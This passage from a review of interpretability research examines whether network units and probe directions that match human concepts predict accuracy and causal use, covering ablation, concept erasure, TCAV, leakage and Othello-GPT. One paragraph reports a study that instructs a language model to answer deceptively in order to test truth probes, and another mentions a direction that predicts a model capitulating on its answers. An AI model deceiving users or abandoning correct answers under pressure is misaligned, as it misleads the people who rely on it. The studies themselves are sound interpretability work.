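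NMI is sensitive to a different harmless change, rescaling an activation. If one activation becomes 100 times larger and the next layer's weights for it become 100 times smaller, the network's answers stay the same. The IoUs also stay the same, since each unit has its own cut-off. But the distances between photographs now depend almost entirely on that one activation, so K-means may produce quite different clusters. Either score can therefore change without any change in the network's behaviour.

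### Why concepts line up with units

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) trace the alignment between concepts and units to the activation function. The usual one, ReLU, acts on each unit separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, it turns the sums (1, −1) from two units into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first would give (0, −1.41), which ReLU would turn into (0, 0), losing the information that the first unit was active. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible linear changes that can be made before ReLU and undone by a linear change after it are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. A network with ReLU therefore can't rotate its axes freely during training, whereas a layer without an activation function doesn't have this constraint.

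They tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units that matched a concept fell as the rotation increased. It didn't fall in a version without ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. Before any rotation, these two networks had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50. A low count of matching units may therefore reflect where the designers put the activation functions.

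### Same accuracy, different numbers of detectors

Training methods can have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues trained several copies of AlexNet to recognise places. Three copies that differed only in their random starting weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. A copy trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, reached 49.2% and had more detectors for textures but fewer for objects. Batch normalisation, which adjusts the activations in each layer to a standard mean and spread, raised accuracy slightly to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Because the three repeats were so similar, random variation is unlikely to explain these differences. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, which has much the same result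 as multiplying by Q.

A network can also gain detectors without gaining accuracy. Network Dissection removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, averaged each unit's activation map instead, and tripled the number of units in the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Accuracy fell by 0.5%, but the layer had many more unique detectors. More units mean more chances of matching a concept by luck, but luck is probably not the main cause, because widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Removing the fully connected layers may also have contributed to the increase.

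One of Bau and colleagues' results does support a link between the number of object detectors and accuracy. For each of many networks, they trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer to recognise human actions, a task the network had not learned. Networks with more object detectors generally did better. However, the results formed two clusters, one for networks trained with labels and one for networks trained without. If training with labels increases both the number of detectors and the accuracy, the two clusters will produce a correlation even if detectors make no difference within either cluster. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than a ResNet-152 trained on places. Bau and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the concepts suit the task. For example, a guitar detector should be more useful for recognising actions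 than a ceiling detector.

### NMI and ImageNet accuracy

Laina and colleagues compared their reverse-probing results with linear accuracy, which is how often a linear classifier trained on a network's activations names the right ImageNet class. Across the ResNet-50 models, linear accuracy correlated strongly with the reverse probe's accuracy at naming clusters. However, individual NMI scores can follow linear accuracy only loosely. An epoch is one pass through the training photographs, and NMI is multiplied by 100.

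| Model | Epochs | Linear accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-v2 | 200 | 67.6% | 68.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 200 | 67.7% | 64.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | 800 | 71.1% | 69.0 |
| SwAV | 200 | 73.9% | 69.2 |
| SwAV | 400 | 74.6% | 69.1 |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.3% | 68.8 |
| DINO | 800 | 75.3% | 68.7 |

PCL-v2 and DINO have almost the same NMI, although DINO's accuracy is nearly eight points higher. Longer training improved both accuracy and NMI for MoCo-v2, but only accuracy for SwAV. The overall correlation depends heavily on weaker models such as CMC, which has an accuracy of 58.6% and an NMI of 52.0. Among the eleven ResNet-50 results with an accuracy of at least 73%, the correlation between accuracy and NMI is about −0.2. So few results in such a narrow range don't show a real negative relationship, but NMI clearly can't rank good models by accuracy.

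Part of the reason is that K-means can miss distinctions that a linear classifier picks out from a few activations. Laina and colleagues observe that methods that form clusters during training, including PCL-v2, generally have a higher NMI than other methods of similar accuracy. This may be because such training produces the compact groups that K-means finds well. The architecture matters too. DINO's accuracy was only 2.9 points higher with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) than with a ResNet-50, but its NMI was 12.7 points higher.

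The correlation that remains is partly circular. Linear accuracy measures how well a network's activations predict ImageNet labels, and the same labels are among the concepts in the reverse probe. The labels account for 67.7 of MoCo-v3's total NMI of 71.5, compared with 47.7 of 55.9 for the less accurate MoCo-v1. MoCo-v3 therefore gains 20 points from the ImageNet labels, but the other concepts add 3.8 points, down from 8.2 in MoCo-v1, perhaps because the ImageNet labels leave them less to explain. This makes the correlation weak evidence that accurate networks match human concepts in general. A fairer test would leave out the ImageNet labels, or measure accuracy on a task with different labels.

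### When a good match is a bad sign

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports that a closer match between units and concepts went with better performance in one network and worse performance in another. The method extends network dissection by describing a unit with several labels joined by AND, OR and NOT. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, one unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten labels, which included baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, raised this to 0.17. Across all 512 units in the layer, allowing up to ten labels instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

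Some of this increase is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a shorter one. The search can also miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, because Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best at each step and extended those. Checking every formula would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. One of these seemed to detect vertical rails, which had no label, and its formula listed cradles, buses and fire escapes instead. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

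For each unit, they then calculated the network's accuracy on only the inputs that activated that unit. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (r = 0.31), but IoU accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units. This correlation also doesn't show that the units caused the correct answers, because a unit for swimming pools might be active on photographs that are easy to classify.

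The second network classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For this network, the correlation was strongly negative (r = −0.60). The available concepts were individual words, parts of speech, and the proportion of words that the two sentences shared. None of these is enough to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that matches them closely is probably detecting a shortcut. One unit favoured "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. "A man is cooking" and "A person is cooking" would activate it, although the first sentence implies the second.

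The high IoU in such a case is correct, because the label accurately describes what activates the unit, but the label describes a poor rule. The network was less accurate when its best-matched units were active. It should have been more accurate if overlap were evidence of understanding regardless of the concept.

### Training for and against selective units

Correlations like these leave open whether specialised units make a network better. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this directly by rewarding or penalising specialisation during training. They measured how strongly each unit favours one of the network's output classes:

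SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for horses and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 2/4 = 0.5. The network then learned to minimise

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them.

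Discouraging selectivity often didn't reduce accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reached an accuracy of 51.6% with an average selectivity of 0.35. Discouraging selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as the normal one. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 25%.

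The penalty could have rotated the selectivity away from individual units, as Q does, without reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so rotation can't be the whole explanation. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity hardly changed, which makes sense because a network has to separate the classes somewhere before it can label them.

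But class selectivity is not the same as a match with a concept. In the small classifier of cars, bicycles, boats and horses, a unit that responds equally to cars and bicycles because both have wheels has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that responds only to cars has a selectivity of 1. A penalty on selectivity might therefore favour units for parts that several classes share. The experiment is good evidence that image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes, but much weaker evidence that they don't need concepts such as "wheel".

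### A claim that the two rise together

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, argue that interpretability and accuracy are positively correlated. Their method describes each image by a list of concept strengths, which it calculates from the network's activations, and keeps only the strongest ones. A linear classifier then tries to name the image from this list alone. The basis of their score is the accuracy that survives:

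retention = accuracy from the concepts / accuracy from the original activations

The full score combines the retention for many numbers of concepts. A large vision transformer was 88.0% accurate on ImageNet from its original activations and 86.9% from concepts, a retention of 98.7%. For a smaller, less accurate one, the figures were 80.6% and 78.5%, a lower retention of 97.4%. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with four sets of concepts and four collections of images. It was clearest among networks of the same design but different sizes, and there were exceptions between designs.

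This score is itself a ratio of two accuracies. This is a problem because a network whose activations separate the classes by a wide margin will lose less accuracy when a method discards some information, whether or not the remaining directions mean anything to people. For word concepts, the method used 4,751 directions on ImageNet, but a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 activations, so even random directions would preserve all the information until the method began to drop the weaker ones. This applies less to the sets of visual concepts, which had only 200 directions. Replacing the concepts with random directions would show how much of the score depends on the concepts.

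The ratio can also be high when accuracy is very low. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, whether its predictions come from its activations or from concepts, so its retention is 100%. Shen and colleagues saw high scores at the start of training for this reason. They consider this irrelevant to fully trained networks, but it means the score can't be used to test whether a network has learned anything.

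Their other evidence is that training a network to do well on a simplified version of the score made it more accurate. ResNet-50 improved from 75.7% to 77.4%, and three newer networks improved by 0.2 to 0.5 points. But the simplified version replaces the named concepts with directions that the network learns, so the improvement doesn't show that human concepts helped. In a related comparison, accuracy was 76.6% when the method kept every direction and 77.1% at the best setting for dropping some. Most of the gain over 75.7% therefore came without pressure to use fewer directions.

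In one set of tests, a small ConvNeXt was more accurate than ResNet-50, at 82.4% against 75.7%, but Godfrey and colleagues found far fewer units that matched concepts in a comparable ConvNeXt. These results are compatible because class information can be easy to extract from a whole layer even when its individual units match few concepts. The claim that interpretable networks are more accurate can therefore be true for one measure of interpretability and false for another.

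### Tests with people and with larger models

Testing people directly requires neither a fixed list of concepts nor a ratio of accuracies. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. The nine networks ranged in ImageNet accuracy from about 60% to 85%, but participants were right about 80% of the time for all of them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest of the nine. Participants' scores also fell sharply when the two new images activated the unit less extremely, so 80% overstates how well they understood the units.

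Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because seeing what the unit did not respond to let them rule out one of the answers. With the strongly activating examples, the scores were 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. The order reverses when these scores are measured against the new baselines, since the ResNet gains 23 points and the transformer about 26.

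They therefore used a different test on six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of a sparse-autoencoder feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image, or described it in words. A click score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The supervised transformer, trained on labelled photographs, scored 86.0. Four general-purpose models of about the same size scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71.0. The descriptions gave similar results. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but those descriptions agreed with one another the least.

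Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any of the tasks they examined. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. Using ImageNet photographs may also have favoured the supervised models. Interpretability did correlate with how concentrated a feature's activity was within an image and with how well the model's broad categories matched people's, but not with agreement on finer distinctions. Matches with human labels may therefore not all be equally informative.

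*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) partly supports the opposite view. It measures interpretability automatically, by how clear and consistent a unit's example images are, and finds lower scores in smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. But it also finds lower scores in vision transformers, so a link within one family of networks again does not extend to another.

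Language models, too, can improve without matching human categories much better. Shani and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. The AMI between its clusters and human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then increased only slowly over the remaining 457,000. If the model kept getting better at language during those later steps, as language models normally do, its AMI rose little as it improved.

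### When the link holds

Concept scores are most likely to follow accuracy when the labels cover what the task requires and the networks have similar designs but differ widely in quality. Reverse probing with ImageNet labels is the extreme case, because those labels define the task. The link is weaker among networks that are all good. It can disappear when the networks differ in width, activation functions or training method, and can reverse when the labels mostly describe shortcuts.

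Even a strong correlation would not show that matching concepts makes a network accurate, because training could improve both independently. In Bau and colleagues' scene network, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, while the network was also learning to recognise scenes. The number of detectors and the accuracy would rise together over that period even if the network did not use the detectors.

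## Does the model use the parts that match?

In an intervention, researchers change something inside a trained network and measure how the output responds. This can show whether a network that has object detectors also relies on them, which is one of Freiesleben and Harding's criteria for representation.

Researchers can remove either units or directions. Ablating a unit means setting its activation to zero for every input.

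Removing a direction suits concepts whose evidence is spread over many units. If a probe has found the direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Suppose a photograph produces two activations, h = (3, 1), and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · ŵ = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6ŵ from h gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08). Removing the component along ŵ in this way makes the probe's weighted sum 0 for every photograph, including this one.

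A third method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), calculates how a prediction would respond to a slight increase in the concept, without removing anything.

### Removing units from classifiers

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for a network's accuracy. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective units even tended to matter less.

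Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes hides the damage. They silenced units one at a time in an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Silencing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Overall accuracy is the average over the classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class lowers it by 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

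For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates a unit's importance, because one of so many classes may do badly by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy.

Removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class, though class selectivity predicted this loss better. It also tended to reduce overall accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units matching a concept contribute to many classes, as when a bed unit helps the network recognize both hostels and bedrooms.

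Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from a VGG-16 network trained on the same kinds of place. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger groups gave a sharper contrast:

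| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced the network's accuracy to 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

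Bau and colleagues chose these units for the damage that removing them caused, and then looked at their labels. The experiment therefore shows that important units can match sensible concepts, but it doesn't show that a unit with a high IoU is important. They also found that units important to many classes had higher IoUs than units important to one class or none, which is more relevant to the score.

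### Trees and doors in generated pictures

In image generators, researchers have chosen units by IoU and then tested them, an approach introduced in *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its units act before the picture exists, so a unit that matches "tree" cannot be detecting trees in the picture, but may help draw them.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in one layer of a generator of church scenes by their IoU with "tree". Silencing the top 20 removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them. In another test, they switched on the 20 units that best matched "door". Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

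This is the most direct evidence that IoU can find parts a network uses, because the researchers picked the units by their labels and the effects matched those labels. The dependence on location is also a modest sign that the generator connects doors with buildings. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also draw trees. Similarly, a kitchen generator could draw large windows while its best-known window unit stayed inactive.

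### Small effects and spare copies

Freiesleben finds the 2018 ablations unconvincing. He puts the average loss for a class at about 8% and treats the 50-point loss as an extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's aeroplane units would make it only slightly worse at detecting aeroplanes.

These studies didn't test that particular prediction, but their results for groups of units make it doubtful. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. However, these units were chosen for the damage their removal would do, so removing 37 units chosen for a shared label might have a smaller effect.

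A common explanation for small effects is that a network holds spare copies of its information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example in which a layer stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy changes nothing if the later layers use only the second, but it ruins the answer if they use only the first, even though the fact is still present in the second. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos suggest that such redundancy may explain why studies of single units disagree, and they note that selectivity looked mildly beneficial when researchers removed several units together.

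Training can make a network more redundant. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout in its last convolutional layer, single units in that layer mattered much less to any class than in the original network, and fewer of them matched concepts. The new network was 2% less accurate, so it performed nearly as well by working differently.

Language models have the same problem. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words changed predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends removing the direction those units share instead.

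Redundancy is a good explanation for small effects only if someone tests it. If spare copies explain those effects, removing enough copies should eventually hurt the model's performance.

### Erasing a concept completely

Jiang found that removing one direction from a network's activations usually leaves the information in place. The test networks tracked simple quantities, such as whether a string of digits had so far contained an odd number of ones. After deleting the direction a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked, for instance 0.988 against 0.987.

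Jiang then kept removing directions until linear probes could do no better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by under 3%. Removing a single direction had lowered one pretrained network's accuracy by just 0.02%, but removing the whole set eliminated almost all of it. So a removal test is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a readable concept unless a probe newly trained after the removal also fails to find the concept.

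Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already used repeated removal to study BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until they did barely better than always giving the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

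| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasing | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
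| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but erasing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much erasure hurt BERT's predictions. They conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the later parts of the network use the information.

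The result for phrase boundaries supports that conclusion better than the lack of correlation does. The correlation was calculated from only six properties, and raw accuracy overstates how well the probe does on named entities, where always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time. If we rank the properties by how much the probe improves on that kind of guessing, the rank correlation with the damage rises to about 0.77. This figure may also be misleading, because ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. For grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage.

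The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues had BERT predict hidden words, as it did in training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, so BERT may make some use of that information after all.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found a weakness in the original erasure method. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the method did. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, which remove information more precisely.

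### Features in newer language models

More recent interventions suggest that how well a probe works is only loosely related to how much the model uses the probe's direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing directions that predict whether a language model will capitulate by changing its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the weaker one was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but a barely significant probe score is evidently poor evidence that a model uses the direction.

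*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined arithmetic in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. On average, removing the directions that probes had found for the main concepts lowered the measured output by 0.85 logits more than a control of the same size did. A logit is the raw score for a possible answer before the model converts it to a probability. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.03.

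In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and examined an existing probe for truth. They ranked sparse autoencoder features in two ways, by alignment with the probe's direction and by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

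Removing 16 features that were on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13.0% of statements, compared with 6.1% for 16 that were only on the probe's list and 1.0% for 16 random ones. Removing 54 shared features reversed 26.9%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it had not simply broken down.

The shared features had an advantage partly because Tiwari and colleagues selected them for their influence on the answer. Features favoured only by the probe still had six times the effect of random ones, so matching the probe was some evidence of use, though much weaker than a direct test. The changes also did not make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and only four switched the other way.

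### Sensitivity without removal

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, a researcher collects photographs of striped things, and random photographs for contrast. A linear classifier separates their activations, and the direction v at right angles to its dividing line becomes the concept vector for "striped". For each zebra photograph x, TCAV computes

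S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the zebra score, which gives the effect of slightly increasing each activation. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. A small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9.

Even a random set of photographs yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds.

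TCAV measures whether a concept affects a network's answer, which a probe's accuracy does not. Two networks could detect stripes equally well even if stripes affected the answer of only one. But the TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, so an effect of 0.04 counts the same as an effect of 4. TCAV also has the problem Räz raised, that any set of examples fits more than one concept.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to follow concepts through training. It measures how sensitive a language model's loss, or prediction error, is to small changes in the model's activations. The paper's Concept Energy score measures how strongly that sensitivity concentrates on the directions a probe uses for a concept.

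If a concept uses k of a layer's d directions, a random set of the same size would receive a share k/d of the sensitivity on average. Wang and colleagues compare the actual share π with that figure:

enrichment = log₂(π / (k/d))

They compute the same quantity for a control probe that learns random labels for words, and subtract:

Concept Energy = enrichment for the concept − enrichment for the control

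For parts of speech, k is 15, and Pythia-410M has 1,024 activations per layer, so the expected share is about 1.5%. If the actual share were 11.7%, or eight times as much, the enrichment would be 3. If the control's directions received 2.9%, or twice the expected share, its enrichment would be 1. The Concept Energy would then be 2, meaning the loss was four times as concentrated on parts of speech as on the control.

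Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, from word frequency to grammatical relations and types of noun, at 19 checkpoints in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Probe scores usually rose and then levelled off. Concept Energy often rose and fell, and in about 45% of cases a layer had more than one peak for the same concept. The first peak came before the steepest rise in the probe score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. But this order depends on how the timing of Concept Energy is defined. When it was defined as the point at which half of the total had accumulated, Concept Energy came first for only four concepts in each model.

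In Pythia-410M, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 297, and Concept Energy peaked around step 357. The model's own preference for correct verbs did not improve fastest until around step 1,414. A good probe score therefore appeared well before the corresponding behaviour.

Wang and colleagues state that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a concept. The effect of slightly changing a concept's strength can differ greatly from the effect of removing the concept. Suppose the loss is (a − 1)², where a is a concept's strength in the activations. At a = 1 the gradient is zero, so the loss seems insensitive to the concept, but setting a to 0 would remove the concept and raise the loss from 0 to 1.

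### When a correctly named unit carries something else

Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of concepts that people have labelled, then base the final answer only on those predictions. This design doesn't guarantee that the network uses the named concepts, because a unit that predicts its concept correctly can also carry other information, a problem called leakage.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). Suppose a unit for "high grade" outputs 0.95 for high-grade tumours that have spread and 0.75 for those that have not. Both round to 1, so the unit looks perfectly accurate. But the final layer can still distinguish 0.95 from 0.75, so it can use the grade unit to infer the stage.

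To expose leakage, researchers replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the final layer depends only on the concepts, its answers should stay the same or improve. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that predicted concepts almost equally well:

| Test collection | Concept accuracy of the two models | Accuracy lost to leakage when given the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (tables of numbers) | 99.3% and 99.5% | 0 and 30.1 points |
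| dSprites (simple shapes) | 99.3% and 99.2% | 0 and 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67.4 points |

In the last pair, both models predicted every concept correctly, but one was right only about a third of the time when given the true concepts. A concept score based only on whether the predicted labels were right or wrong could not have distinguished the two models.

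Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage with mutual information. They compare how much the unit and the true concept each reveal about the final answer, and treat any excess from the unit as leakage. They found more leakage when training put little weight on the concepts, when the list omitted concepts the task required, and when the final layer was too simple for the task. An ablation would show that such a unit matters, but some of the damage could come from losing the leaked information.

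### Concepts that do not account for the answer

Other methods find concepts inside an ordinary network and present them as the reasons for its answer. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) tests whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect the network's actual computation. The test adds up the concepts, weighted by the importance the explanation assigns to each, and checks whether the total reproduces the network's output for every class.

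They first checked the tests other researchers had used. One gave a perfect result to explanations with random importances. Another matched the network's top answer 97.6% of the time when the concepts were entirely random, but only 9.0% when they were exactly right.

Kumar and Ahuja then evaluated seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. The best, which used a sparse autoencoder, reproduced the model's top answer 99.2% of the time but put about 20% of the probability on the wrong classes. Another matched the top answer 99.7% of the time but misplaced 38% of the probability. They conclude that none was faithful. The test allowed only five concepts per class and covered only the last layer, so a faithful explanation with more concepts may still be possible. But the results show that a set of recognisable concepts can leave out much of what determines the output.

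Critics object to tests that delete concepts, and their criticism applies to ablation generally. Setting an activation to zero may leave part of the concept in place, affect other concepts, or produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units as a comparison is a partial safeguard, because it shows how much damage comes from disturbing the network at all.

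### What an overlap score gains from an intervention

An overlap score suggests what a unit responds to, and an ablation shows which of the model's answers depend on that unit. A stricter test combines the two. Before removing the unit, a researcher uses its concept scores to predict which answers will get worse.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use a unit's IoUs with all the concepts to predict which class its removal would hurt most. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38.7% of the test units, whereas guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Predictions from the unit's selectivity for each class were right for 38.1%, so the IoUs were as informative about a unit's role as a measure based on the classes.

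Suppose, again with invented figures, that a high IoU for "wheel" has raised the probability that a model understands wheels from 50% to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A researcher then removes the matching units, and the model gets worse only at recognizing wheeled vehicles. If this happens in 90% of high-scoring models that understand wheels and 45% of those that don't, the odds double to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If the removal doesn't have this effect, the odds fall to 3 × 0.10/0.55, or about 0.55 to 1, a probability of about 35%.

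With these figures, the intervention changes confidence that the model understands wheels most when its result contradicts the score. That confidence would drop less if the network might hold spare copies, because removing the matching parts could then leave even a model that understands wheels unharmed.

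## Does a good score predict competence with the concept?

A network can use parts whose activations match a concept and still fail to apply the concept outside the task it learned. A direct test would score how well many models' activations match a concept, then check which models apply it correctly in unfamiliar cases. Most researchers have measured either the match or the competence, but not both. The best-studied case where both were measured is a small network that learned the board game Othello.

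### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as C5, with no board, colours or rules, and its task was to predict the next move.

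On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict what was on each square from the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives the share of squares each probe classified correctly in its best layer.

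| Probe | Labels | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Two-layer network | black, white, empty | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | – | 99.6% |

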